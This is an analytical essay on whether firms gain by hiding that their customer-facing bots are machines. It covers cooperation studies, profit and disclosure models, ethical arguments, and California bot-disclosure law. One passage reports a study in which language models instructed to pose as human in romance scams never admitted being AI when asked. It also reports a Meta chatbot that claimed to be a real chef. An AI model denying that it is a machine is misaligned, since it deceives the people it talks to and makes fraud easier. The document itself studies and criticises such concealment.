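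In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. The divider gains nothing by giving, so she would share only out of concern for the other player or for doing the right thing. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, which fit the definition of strategic economic behaviour, self-interest can also favour treating the partner well, because the partner may refuse or retaliate. A machine partner can do this too, which may be why the label matters less in such games.

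The first player's decision in the Trust game clearly shows behavioural trust, but the second player's is harder to classify. Although the game is strategic, her partner has already moved, so she is in much the same position as the dictator in a dictator game. Converted to the same scale, the American results of Karpus and colleagues give a g of about 0.09 for first players, −0.27 in the prisoner's dilemma and −0.90 for second players. Changing only what the participant had to decide therefore produced nearly the whole range of the pooled averages within one study.

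Any claim that people do or do not cooperate less with machines therefore depends on which decisions count as cooperation. The loss is substantial if sharing in a dictator game counts, but there is almost none if only strategic games do. Sorting the decisions also required judgement. The first author did most of the sorting after collecting the data but before calculating any averages, and two senior colleagues each checked a random 15 percent.

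### How firm the averages are

The result for strategic games is compatible with a modest machine penalty. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where half of the participants cooperate, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a g of −0.09 means that cooperation is about 4 points lower. The interval runs from 9 points lower to half a point higher. The conversion is different for repeated games because cooperation rates over many rounds vary less between people than single choices do. A 10-point gap is a g of 0.2 in the one-shot game, but 0.33 in a repeated game where individual cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 30 points.

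Zhou and colleagues also calculated that the data favour no difference over some difference by about 4 to 1 for strategic behaviour and 13 to 1 for behavioural trust. However, the calculation assumed that any real difference had an even chance of being larger than 0.7, so a small but real loss would look more like no difference. If they had assumed that any difference was likely to be small, the evidence on strategic behaviour would have been roughly balanced.

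The averages for prosocial behaviour and moral engagement are far from zero, but they come from only nine and eight studies. The researchers left out unpublished work and tested for signs of publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, so they did not test these two averages. If journals preferred to publish striking differences, both averages are too large.

Across all tasks, people were about equally satisfied with machines and humans. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same review, broke this result down by type of task. People were more satisfied with machines in oppositional tasks, where the two sides' goals conflict (g = 0.49, six studies). Satisfaction did not differ significantly in cooperative tasks (g = −0.08, 15 studies).

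This agrees with the Osaka bargaining experiment, in which students reported less anger and disappointment with GPT-5.4 than with each other. Discussing a different meta-analysis, Holger Roschk of Aalborg University suggests that a machine's "insensitivity" can be disarming, for example when an algorithm rejects a loan application. But people can be more satisfied with a machine without cooperating with it more. A customer might prefer to argue with one because she finds a machine easier to refuse.

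### A group with one AI member

Zhou and colleagues covered only two-party interactions. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested whether people cooperate less when one member of their group is an AI. They put three people and a bot in each group and told some groups that the bot was an AI and others that it was human. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

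The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost a net 0.625 tokens. If everyone contributed everything, each player finished the round with 150 tokens, and if nobody contributed, each kept 100.

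In the study by Mutzner and colleagues, contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, regardless of the label. Among the 236 participants in the final sample, those in groups with an "AI" contributed an estimated 0.4 tokens less than those in groups with a supposed fourth human. The 90 percent interval ran from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more, so the researchers concluded that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. They chose that threshold after registering their plan. Their analysis treated participants as independent, although the three participants in each group saw the same totals, so the true margin of error is probably wider.

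Participants contributed more when the rest of the group had contributed more in the previous round, and equally so under both labels. Mutzner and colleagues call this "bounded normative equivalence", meaning that people followed the same norms of cooperation under either label, at least when they could not see who had contributed what. However, the link with the group's behaviour is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned only the label and the bot's strategy. A bot that always contributed everything put 1,000 more tokens into the account over the game than one that contributed nothing, yet people's contributions differed by only a few tokens. Since people barely reacted to the bot's strategy, it is not surprising that its label also had little effect.

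The feedback probably muted both effects. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell whether the AI had been generous or selfish, and the AI made only one of the four contributions. They also could not withhold money from the AI alone, because two thirds of the money their contributions gave to others went to the two other people in the group.

Including one AI among three partners is also a weak test of how people treat AI in general. If people would contribute 10 fewer tokens when all their partners were machines, a single machine might lower contributions by about a third of that, or 3.3 tokens. The experiment could not rule out an effect of that size. Mutzner and colleagues cite an earlier study by Makovi and colleagues that found a clear machine penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines.

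About 19 percent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the description of their group. Excluding them raised the main regression's estimate of the extra tokens people contributed under the human label from 1.1 to 3.1. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but an increase is what one would expect if disbelief had hidden part of an effect.

### Partners that keep their promises

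In a Hong Kong study by Y.-L. Ng, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), participants played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative or uncooperative partner, which was either an AI or a human. They could see what their partner promised and whether it kept its promise. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, 80 to 90 percent of participants cooperated too, and more than 75 percent kept their promise. When the partner proposed cooperation and then cooperated, about 60 to 80 percent of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation themselves, whether the partner was an AI or a human.

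These ranges show that people can cooperate a lot with a reliable AI, but the label may still have made a difference. A range of 60 to 80 percent is wide enough to contain the 15-point gap that Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found in Spain. The study appeared online in August 2022, before ChatGPT, so its participants were willing to cooperate with an AI without having used modern chatbots. Anwar and Georgalos similarly found that once players could chat, they cooperated no less with GPT-5.2 than with a human.

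### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement between studies is probably chance. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones by 13 percentage points in the American study, 7 in the British one and 3 in the experiment by Bazazi and colleagues. The Spanish and Japanese studies found no significant gap. A true average gap of about 5 points, with some variation between samples, could produce all of these results. Whether researchers reported a machine penalty or a null finding would then depend partly on how many people they recruited.

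The far larger gap among American second players in the Trust game cannot be due to chance. It was probably so large because those players could take the money without risking retaliation.

Communication may explain some of the differences in results between repeated games. Players could not talk in the 2019 experiment, where the label had a clear effect. Players in the Hong Kong study and the GPT-5.2 experiment could make promises or chat, and the researchers found no clear penalty. A promise gives a player something besides the label to base her expectations on. But communication does not always remove the penalty. In the experiment with selfish, cooperative and fair AI agents, players exchanged messages before every choice, yet the penalty disappeared only for the fair agents.

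The size of the stakes does not explain the pattern. Contributing all 100 tokens in the public goods game cost a player only about 4 pence, so people may not have cared enough to treat the AI differently. But the loan and freight trials both involved real money or work, yet their results differed greatly. None of these studies varied only the stakes.

Culture may matter, as the smaller gap in the Trust game in Japan suggests. Participants in the public goods experiment were 36 percent South African, 20 percent British and 15 percent American, whereas the samples in which researchers had found exploitation were mostly American. The meta-analysis cannot settle the question because Zhou and colleagues looked for differences between countries only where results varied significantly from study to study, which excluded prosocial behaviour, moral engagement and strategic games.

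Researchers found both null results and penalties before and after ChatGPT's release. The null results came from the Hong Kong study before the release, and from the experiments with groups and with GPT-5.2 after it. The later penalties include the lower earnings of players labelled as AI in the 2026 three-player bargaining game. Familiarity with language models may still have changed how people respond, but these studies differ in too many other ways to show whether it did.

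### Why the averages do not give the disclosure cost

No matter how many studies it includes, a pooled comparison of human and machine partners can estimate how much disclosure reduces cooperation only if the partners differ in nothing but their label. Zhou and colleagues came closer than most by requiring equal performance, but many of the studies they included compared a person with a visibly different machine.

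In the preprint by Zhou and colleagues, people rated machines as clearly less competent than humans when the two looked different (g = −0.61), but not significantly so when they looked alike (g = −0.17). For likeability, the corresponding figures were −0.54 and −0.06. A telephone bot sounds the same whether or not it announces that it is a machine, so the comparisons with matching appearance are more relevant to its operator. In studies where people only imagined the interaction, they rated machines much lower than humans on qualities such as rapport and empathy (g = −0.71), but the difference disappeared in real-time interactions (g = 0.08).

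Meta-analyses of customer research have the same limitation. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes*, found that customers on average responded less favourably to AI. Their analysis also contains 468 results, but it is a separate project with 82,751 participants. It combines cases where AI replaced people with cases where a firm added AI to a process that had not used it before, and neither kind of case compares a hidden bot with a disclosed one. Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 1,191 results and likewise writes that customers still tend to react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones.

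The public goods experiment labelled the same bots as both human and machine, so it measured the effect of disclosure on cooperation, although people could hardly see what the bot did. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that varied people's beliefs about their partner in personal conversations. The AI created more emotional closeness than humans did when participants thought it was a person, but they felt less connected when they knew it was a machine.

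## What a firm gains by hiding its bot, and whether hiding can be justified

A firm that already uses a bot to sell by telephone needs three figures to decide whether to disclose it: the earnings it would lose by disclosing, the chance that someone exposes a hidden bot, and the penalty that would follow. In the example below, the two percentage losses come from the field trials, and all the other inputs are invented.

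Suppose a hidden bot makes 100,000 calls, 5 percent of them end in a purchase, and each purchase brings the firm a margin of €50. The firm then earns 5,000 × €50 = €250,000. If the chance of exposure is 2 percent, disclosure is more profitable only when 2 percent of the penalty is more than the earnings the firm would lose by disclosing.

| | Disclosure cuts sales by 79.7% | Disclosure cuts sales by 11% |
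|---|---|---|
| Earnings when hidden | €250,000 | €250,000 |
| Earnings when disclosed | €50,750 | €222,500 |
| Gain from hiding | €199,250 | €27,500 |
| Penalty needed if the chance of exposure is 2% | €9.96 million | €1.4 million |
| Penalty needed if the chance of exposure is 60% | €332,000 | €46,000 |

If disclosure caused the larger loss, hiding the bot would still be more profitable on average even with a fine of €9 million, which is 36 times what the whole campaign earned. A firm like the freight platform probably has less to gain from hiding its bot than the smaller loss suggests, because disclosure there reduced responses but not interest in the loads. A firm whose sales held up as well as that interest did would gain nothing by hiding its bot.

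The penalty includes the profit lost when customers leave after exposure, so it differs between firms. A bank with €10 million of future profit depending on its reputation might disclose without any threat of a fine. A company set up for a single campaign has no reputation to lose and may not be able to pay a large fine. Raising the chance of exposure would deter such a company better than raising the fine, because a fine it could pay would then be enough.

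Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, analysed a similar choice on platforms such as YouTube, where creators decide whether to label work they made with AI. In their model, an audience values labelled work at a fraction f of its quality v. A creator who leaves off the label gets the full value v unless the platform's software catches her, which happens with probability β. She then pays a penalty p, and the audience marks her work down by a further factor k for the concealment. Leaving out costs that are the same either way, the two choices are worth:

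- labelling: f × v
- hiding: (1 − β) × v + β × (f × k × v − p)

In the numerical illustrations, β is 0.6 and k is 0.8. With those values and no penalty, labelling pays whenever the audience keeps at least 77 percent of its regard for the work. A seller who would lose 11 percent by disclosing would therefore disclose voluntarily, while one who would lose 79.7 percent would hide. In the telephone example, a fine of about €123,000 would persuade the second seller to disclose. This is less than the €332,000 in the table because the exposed firm also loses most of its sales.

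Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform maximizes its profit by requiring labels only when AI work is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. As the work gets very good, the most profitable penalty for breaking this rule falls to zero. The policy that is most profitable for the platform may not be best for viewers, and requiring labels always lowers creators' total profit.

Their model also assumes that viewers give unlabelled work full credit, no matter how much of it is made by machines. The telephone example makes the same assumption by keeping the hidden bot's purchase rate at 5 percent. This assumption is reasonable for the first firm to hide a bot, but much less reasonable once customers have heard that many firms do it.

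### When people know that bots may be hidden

The following calculation uses invented numbers and does not come from a published study. Suppose 30 percent of partners are bots, and people cooperate 50 percent of the time with partners they know are human and 40 percent of the time with partners they know are bots. If firms disclose every bot, average cooperation is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.47.

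If every bot hides and everyone knows that 30 percent of partners are bots, the result depends on how people treat a partner who has a 30 percent chance of being a bot.

| | Cooperation with bots | Cooperation with humans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bots disclose | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| All hide, and people respond in proportion to the odds | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| All hide, and people treat everyone as human | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
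| All hide, and people treat everyone as a bot | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If people respond in proportion to the odds that their partner is a bot, each bot gains 7 points from hiding and each human loses 3. With seven humans for every three bots, the bots' total gain equals the humans' total loss. The totals match for any other share of bots too, but each human loses more as that share rises. If 90 percent of partners were bots, each bot would gain 1 point and each human would lose 9.

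Concealment can raise total cooperation only if people underestimate how many bots there are, or if they ignore moderate odds of meeting one. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the general theory. Information can make a rational person more or less sure that a given partner is a bot, but her beliefs, averaged over all partners, must match the true share of bots. If her cooperation falls in a straight line as the chance of a bot rises, telling her which partners are bots doesn't change her average cooperation. If her cooperation stays high at first and drops later, it is highest on average when she is told nothing. If it drops at the first suspicion and then levels off, it is highest on average under full disclosure.

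It can be rational to ignore a moderate chance that a partner is a machine. Take the player described earlier, who cooperates if she sees at least a 27 percent chance that her partner will follow grim trigger, and who puts that chance at 35 percent for a human and 20 percent for a machine. If 30 percent of her partners are hidden machines, the chance for an unknown partner is 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 20 = 30.5 percent, so she cooperates with everyone. Once machines make up more than about half of her partners, she defects against everyone, including humans.

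Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example shows how someone could exploit such a threshold. A judge convicts if guilt is at least 50 percent likely, and 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. This implicates 60 percent of defendants, half of them guilty. The judge convicts everyone implicated, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

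The same trick would work with bots. Suppose that 70 of every 100 partners are machines and that the player cooperates with undisclosed partners as long as no more than half of them are machines. An authority in charge of all the machines could disclose 40 of them and hide the other 30 among the 30 humans. The player would then cooperate with those 60 partners, compared with 30 under full disclosure and none under full concealment.

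Firms deciding separately would hide more than 30 machines. Each firm that disclosed would see that it could do better by hiding, and that one more hidden bot would barely change the odds. If they all hid their bots, the player would stop trusting anybody, and the hidden bots and the humans would both lose their advantage. Each firm ignores most of the damage when it decides, because suspicion mostly hurts everyone else who makes similar calls.

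*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) gives some idea of how suspicion affects honest people. Participants in this experiment paid to punish others for using language models. They punished people who only reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could observe.

Humans could try to escape suspicion by proving that they are human. If half of the humans in the 30 percent example did so, bots would make up 46 percent of the partners without proof, and cooperation with those partners would fall from 47 to 45 percent. The other humans would then have a stronger reason to prove it too, and this would continue until everyone assumed that a partner without proof was a bot. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises the older version of this argument by the economists Grossman and Milgrom, in which customers assume the worst about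 a firm that does not disclose its product's quality.

The argument works only if bots cannot fake the proof of being human. Saying "I am human" is not enough, because any bot can say it. *Personhood credentials* (2024) discusses digital credentials that would show that a real person is behind an account. It also warns that if one credential could open unlimited accounts, people would verify themselves and then hand the accounts to AI.

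In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023) modelled whether a minority of artificial agents could move people towards fairer offers in the ultimatum game. The people in the model copy whichever behaviour earns more, and its "honesty" setting is the chance that a person knows her partner is artificial. The agents could achieve the best outcomes without deception in a wide range of conditions, although deception made their task easier in a repeated game of giving.

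Like Wu and colleagues' model, this model leaves out suspicion, because anyone who doesn't know that her partner is artificial treats it exactly as she would a human. In one outcome, which the model's designers did not intend, people become fair to the machines but selfish towards each other.

### The case for agreeing to concealment

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues wrote that the people who deal with a bot must choose whether a firm may hide that it is a machine, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. People might accept concealment if they knew that disclosure makes these interactions go worse and cared enough about better results to put up with deception.

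A firm cannot ask a customer during the call for permission to hide its bot, because the question would reveal the bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore suggest that people would have to agree in advance to a policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances.

One argument for hiding a bot uses the blind audition as a precedent. Major orchestras put a screen between the musicians and the jury, mainly to reduce discrimination against women. The screen also helped orchestras hire better players whom a prejudiced jury might have rejected. If people agree not to know whom they are hiring in order to get a better result, they might also agree not to know whether they are dealing with a machine.

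Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of comparing a hidden bot to a musician auditioning behind a screen. Discrimination against women is a serious wrong, while nobody needs to be fairer to machines. A screen serves both fairness and efficiency, but the efficiency gained by hiding a bot may conflict with respect for the person dealing with it.

The derivation above adds another objection. If people respond to hidden bots in proportion to the odds of meeting one, hiding bots takes cooperation from humans who have done nothing wrong and gives it to the owners of machines. A blind audition also takes from one group to give to another, since an orchestra has a fixed number of seats, but it was meant to take away an advantage that men didn't deserve.

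The jury also knows about the screen, and no juror ends up with a false belief about the player, whereas a customer who takes a bot for a person does. A publicly agreed policy would narrow this difference, since everyone would know a caller might be a machine, but it would also give people a reason to be suspicious.

### Whether an agreed policy could keep the gain

Getting people's consent to hidden bots may be easier than keeping the gain from hiding them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* reports the researchers' view that society will have to negotiate which interactions need transparency and which put efficiency first. A single rule for everyone would also bind people who objected to it. A register could avoid this. People willing not to be told could sign up, and firms would have to disclose their bots to everyone else. Patients in drug trials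 already give similar consent when they agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo.

But anyone who signed up would know that her next caller might be a machine. The register would increase overall cooperation only if she ignored or forgot the odds of that, rather than responding in proportion to them.

The British experiment with ChatGPT comes closest to testing this. Its participants treated unknown partners like humans, even though they expected a good deal of secret delegation. When Dvorak and colleagues asked how much, the average answer was 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. This suggests that a firm could keep some of the gain from hiding its bot even if people knew its policy, at least at first. But the participants got no feedback, and someone who keeps finding out that her callers were machines may become more suspicious.

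In *Chatbots in Disguise*, however, participants complained about a food delivery to a chatbot, a ChatGPT-based agent, a human, or an agent whose identity they did not learn. Only those in the undisclosed group behaved strategically to a significant degree, and they were the least satisfied. If real customers react this way, a firm could do worse by leaving them unsure whether they are talking to a bot than by telling them.

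In Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum proposed that people should be able to find out afterwards whether they had dealt with a bot. This would make a policy of hiding bots, if people had agreed to it, more honest and easier to check. People would also learn how common hidden bots are, which would remove any gain that depended on their underestimating the number. Any remaining gain would have to come from people who know the odds and disregard them, and it would probably last only while hidden bots were a modest share of callers. The policy would therefore need a limit on the number of hidden bots as well as people's consent.

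### Autonomy and dignity

*Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024) offers two tests for when a false belief reduces a person's autonomy, her ability to act according to her own values. Under the intention test, a false belief reduces autonomy if she needed to be right about the matter for her choice to match her intention, as when someone boards a train to Cambridge believing that it goes to Oxford. Under the materiality test, which comes from the law on medical consent, it reduces autonomy if a reasonable person in her position would have taken the truth into account.

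Marchegiani argues that taking a machine for a human fails both tests. In her example, a user called Smith patiently answers questions in a help chat because she wants to be considerate to the employee. There is no employee, so her patience does not achieve what she intended. Marchegiani compares hidden bots to the "hi mum" fraud, in which a stranger writes to a parent as her child and asks for money. The parent and the bot's customer both act on a false belief about who is speaking. But the comparison exaggerates the usual harm, since the parent loses her money and the customer may get exactly the product she was promised.

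Under the materiality test, the main argument for concealment becomes an argument against it. Disclosure reduces a firm's sales because customers take the information into account. When about four in five of the loan sales disappear once people know that the caller is a bot, the firm can hardly say that this fact was irrelevant to them. A larger gain from hiding a bot is therefore stronger evidence that customers would have wanted to know.

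A defender of concealment can reply that the test concerns a reasonable person, and that prejudice against a machine is no more reasonable than the orchestra jury's prejudice was. This reply has some force when the machine does exactly what a person would have done, such as reading out a train time. It is weaker for a loan, because a customer may reasonably want to know whether anyone with experience and judgement is behind the recommendation. In any case, the firm should not be the one to decide that the customer's reasons are bad, because it profits from her ignorance.

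Advance consent could answer some of the worry about autonomy, since people can freely choose not to know something. It does less to answer the argument that van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) make in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* about what people owe themselves. In their account, respect between people is mutual, and someone who makes a demand of another person treats him as able to understand it and answer for himself. They argue that current chatbots cannot respond to moral reasons, so a person who treats one as an equal lowers herself by granting it an authority that it cannot grant in return. They compare her to the Roman senators in the legend about Caligula, who had to heed the "advice" of a horse.

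Customer service is one of their main cases, including help desks that use chatbots covertly. They see no harm in a chatbot that supplies a link for rebooking a flight. A complaint is different because the customer wants a refund and also wants someone to acknowledge that the company wronged her. A chatbot can provide the refund and an apology, but the apology doesn't mean that anyone has acknowledged the wrong.

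This argument supports more than a duty to disclose, because it applies equally to an openly labelled bot that apologises, sympathises and invites people to treat it as a person. It is also hard to reconcile with the advice in the 2019 experiment to treat the bot like a human, although someone can cooperate for points without showing the bot any respect. Van der Rijt and colleagues would not accept a good result as an excuse, since they regard putting one's interests above one's dignity as a failure of self-respect.

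Their account explains less convincingly what is wrong with hidden bots in particular. A customer who thanks a machine has not knowingly lowered herself if she has every reason to think it is a person. Her complaint is against the firm, which misled her.

### Gains shared and gains taken

Very different bots can raise cooperation. If the player who defects against known machines plays five-round games and cooperates because she thinks the machine is human, the effect on her depends on what the machine does.

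| How the hidden bot plays | Change in her earnings | Change in the bot's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates until she defects | From 105 to 150 points | From 68 to 150 points |
| Always defects | From 85 to 68 points | From 85 to 105 points |

Hiding the bot helps a customer only if she was wrong to distrust it. If her caution was justified, the operator profits by getting around it. An operator who claims that hiding its bot is good for customers must therefore show that they misjudge the bot, and a higher cooperation rate does not show this.

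The bot in the 2019 experiment was probably closer to the first kind, because people who cooperated more with it also tended to earn more. The same was true in games between humans, where the correlation was 0.52. Neither correlation proves that a given participant would have earned more by cooperating, since some may have cooperated more simply because their partner did. For a loan, the answer depends on the borrower, as the debt figures showed.

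Everything a scammer gains from a romance scam comes from the person deceived, and no sensible policy of agreed concealment would cover it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested whether ordinary questions would expose a language model instructed to act as a human in such a scam. It put each of five questions or challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 20 times per model, and none of the 300 attempts produced an admission. A policy that got people used to not knowing whether they are talking to a machine would make the scammer's work easier, because a scammer's bot and a permitted hidden bot would sound alike.

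*Disclosure By Design* (Summerfield, 2026) proposes an attractive compromise in which AI systems reveal what they are whenever someone directly asks. Anyone who cares could then find out, without announcements interrupting people who enjoy role-playing with a machine. But the models in the scam test failed to do this when given contrary instructions, so developers would have to make the behaviour hard to override.

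A bot that always answered truthfully when asked if it was a machine would still keep most of its advantage over people who never thought to ask. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate particular people, notes that in casual conversation people assume that others are who they claim to be. Asking is also awkward if the caller may turn out to be human. A rule requiring truthful answers would therefore best protect suspicious customers, who need it least.

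Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, told el-Showk that he hoped for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Talal Rahwan, asked the same question, said that a blanket policy may not be best for every objective. These positions are compatible if the exceptions are narrow. *Who are you?* would likewise reserve undisclosed impersonation for a few low-stakes uses.

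*The Human-or-Machine Matter* (2023) suggests some cases where hiding a bot might be justified, including research and the training of people such as therapists. A trainee therapist can agree at the start of a course that some of her practice patients will be machines, and learn afterwards which ones were. She has a reason to treat them all as human, even if most are likely to be machines, because she is there to practise treating humans. She also benefits from the deception. A restaurant that answers a call from a hidden bot has not agreed to be deceived, and the bot is working for someone else.

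## What California and European Union law require

Even when a firm would profit from hiding its bot, the law may forbid it. California has restricted hidden bots since July 2019, under a law that forbids one kind of deception. The European Union has required disclosure since 2 August 2026, and California will add a stricter duty for large companies on 1 January 2027. Both newer laws require companies to tell people they are dealing with a machine, even if no one meant to deceive them.

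### California's 2018 bot law

The text of Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001), in the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), sets several conditions. A person or company breaks the law only if all of these are true:

1. They use a bot, meaning an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
2. The bot communicates online with someone in California.
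3. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. They do this in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
5. Their aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Even then, they are not liable if they disclose that the account is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people who deal with the bot.

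California's law defines a bot loosely. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, noted that the law does not explain "substantially all", and gave a semi-automated customer-service account as an example of the difficulty. The law also counts corporations as persons, so a company could argue that its bot's posts are the result of a person, the company itself. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the law with almost nothing to forbid.

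The fourth condition limits the law most. Suppose a bank's chatbot calls itself Anna and offers a customer a loan on the terms she will actually get. She is wrong about who is writing to her but not about the loan. If the chatbot also claims to have taken out the same loan, the content is false too, and the bank faces more legal risk. A prosecutor could argue that the writer's identity is part of the content, but then the fourth condition would add nothing to the third.

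Much of the concealment that the field experiments measured therefore falls outside SB 1001, because an undisclosed bot can sell more than a disclosed one without lying about the product.

### Telephone calls and the ten-million threshold

Ordinary telephone calls appear to fall outside SB 1001. The law defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, and a call to a phone number doesn't appear on any of these. A lawyer writing on LexBlog in 2019 also read the law as applying only to online communications. California passed the law a few months after the row over Duplex, but it would not have required Duplex to tell a restaurant that it was a machine. The law isn't limited to text, so it could still cover a spoken conversation in an app or on a website.

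California has a separate rule for automatic diallers, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) summarises. A live person must first say who is calling and why, ask whether the person called agrees to hear a prerecorded message, and say so if the message uses an artificial voice. It is unclear whether this rule applies to a bot that composes its replies during the call, which has no prerecorded message to play.

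SB 1001 also mentions websites and apps with at least ten million monthly visitors from the United States, and some readers have taken this to limit the whole law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote that the law targets large platforms and so spares small businesses. MeriTalk's *New California Law Says Bots Must Introduce Themselves* described it similarly.

California's ban covers deceptive bots on websites of any size, including a small shop's, because it uses the word "online", which has no minimum audience. The audience threshold is part of the definition of an "online platform". The law uses that term only once, to say that it places no duty on the service providers of such platforms, including web hosts and internet providers.

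The bill's history probably explains the leftover definition. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), an earlier version would have required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, to respond quickly to those reports, and to send regular accounts of them to the state's Attorney General. A size threshold made sense for these duties. Legislators later removed the duties but kept the definition.

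### Who can enforce the 2018 law

SB 1001 has no penalties or enforcement clause. WilmerHale's *California Enacts Nation's First Anti-Bot Law* (2018) explained that the Attorney General, and perhaps district and city attorneys, could use the state's Unfair Competition Law to seek $2,500 for each violation. SB 1001 gives private plaintiffs no right to sue, but they might try to use the Unfair Competition Law to get a court order or their money back.

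The effect of a $2,500 penalty depends on how a court counts violations. In the earlier example of a firm that contacts 100,000 people, a penalty of about €10 million was needed to deter concealment when the chance of exposure was 2 percent. If the firm used online chats and each of its 5,000 sales counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $12.5 million. If prosecutors could prove the necessary intent in only 100 conversations, the maximum would be $250,000.

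The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), an analysis of a bill to strengthen the law, cites no case brought under the existing version. There may have been some, but a prosecutor would have found such a case hard to build because companies rarely write down that they intend to deceive people.

### The attempt to cover every humanlike bot

That bill was AB 410, which Assembly Member Wilson introduced in February 2025. According to the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), it would have removed the need to prove intent. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that the bot said it was a bot in its first communication, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead people about its identity. Public prosecutors could have sought a court order or $1,000 for each violation.

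The duty would have applied whatever the bot was for, including customer complaints and health advice. But the version of AB 410 that reached the Senate was narrower in one respect than the law it would have amended, because it covered only bots whose output came from generative AI and that a reasonable person could take for human. It would not have covered scripted bots like those in the older experiments.

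According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the magazine WIRED tested one of Meta's celebrity-style chatbots in 2024. The chat carried a label stating that AI generated the messages, but when reporters asked the bot whether it was an AI, it replied that it was "the real deal" and a private chef. Under SB 1001, the label might protect a company whose bot gave such an answer while selling something. AB 410's rule about truthful answers would have made the reply itself a violation.

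The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and the Senate's judiciary committee approved it by 13 to 0. The Senate's appropriations committee then held the bill on 29 August 2025, stopping it there. *Bots* (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, 2025) had listed unknown but potentially significant court costs, at about $10,500 in staff time for each eight-hour court day. These costs may not have been the reason the bill stalled.

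California did pass a narrower law that year, SB 243, on companion chatbots. These are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, its operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not, even if the operator didn't intend to mislead anyone. Ordinary sales bots are not companion chatbots, so SB 243 did little to change a seller's incentive to hide that its bot is a machine.

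### Customer-service bots at large companies

AB 1609, which California's governor signed on 28 September 2026, applies the same reasonable-person test to customer service. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. These businesses may not represent a customer-service chatbot as human, and if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, they must disclose clearly and conspicuously that the chatbot is artificial.

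The law covers sales as well as support, because its definition of a customer-service chatbot includes bots that serve prospective customers in relation to the sale of goods or services. It also covers telephone calls. The company must disclose in the medium the bot uses, so a notice on a website would not be enough for a bot that phones people.

Customers can also ask for a human during regular business hours. The company must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. Once they reach an employee, the company must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. A company that has "commercially reasonable" procedures designed to meet these targets is acting in good faith, so it does not break the law each time a customer waits 20 minutes. The duty to disclose has no good-faith allowance.

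Legislators softened the right to reach a human as the bill progressed. The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that an early draft gave companies five minutes to provide a human and would have made some of them offer telephone support. Under the final law, a company without a telephone service doesn't have to create one if customers can promptly reach an employee another way. The law also exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, consumer reporting agencies, and some regulated telephone and water services.

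The chaptered text of AB 1609 sets no operative date. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) lists the bill as non-urgent, so the default date of 1 January 2027 applies. The same date appears in the law's provisions on companies that don't already offer telephone support.

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The law does not specify whether each undisclosed conversation counts as a separate violation. If it does, 1,000 conversations could cost a company up to $9.995 million, but if a court treated the whole practice as one violation, the maximum would be $5,000.

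### The European duty to inform

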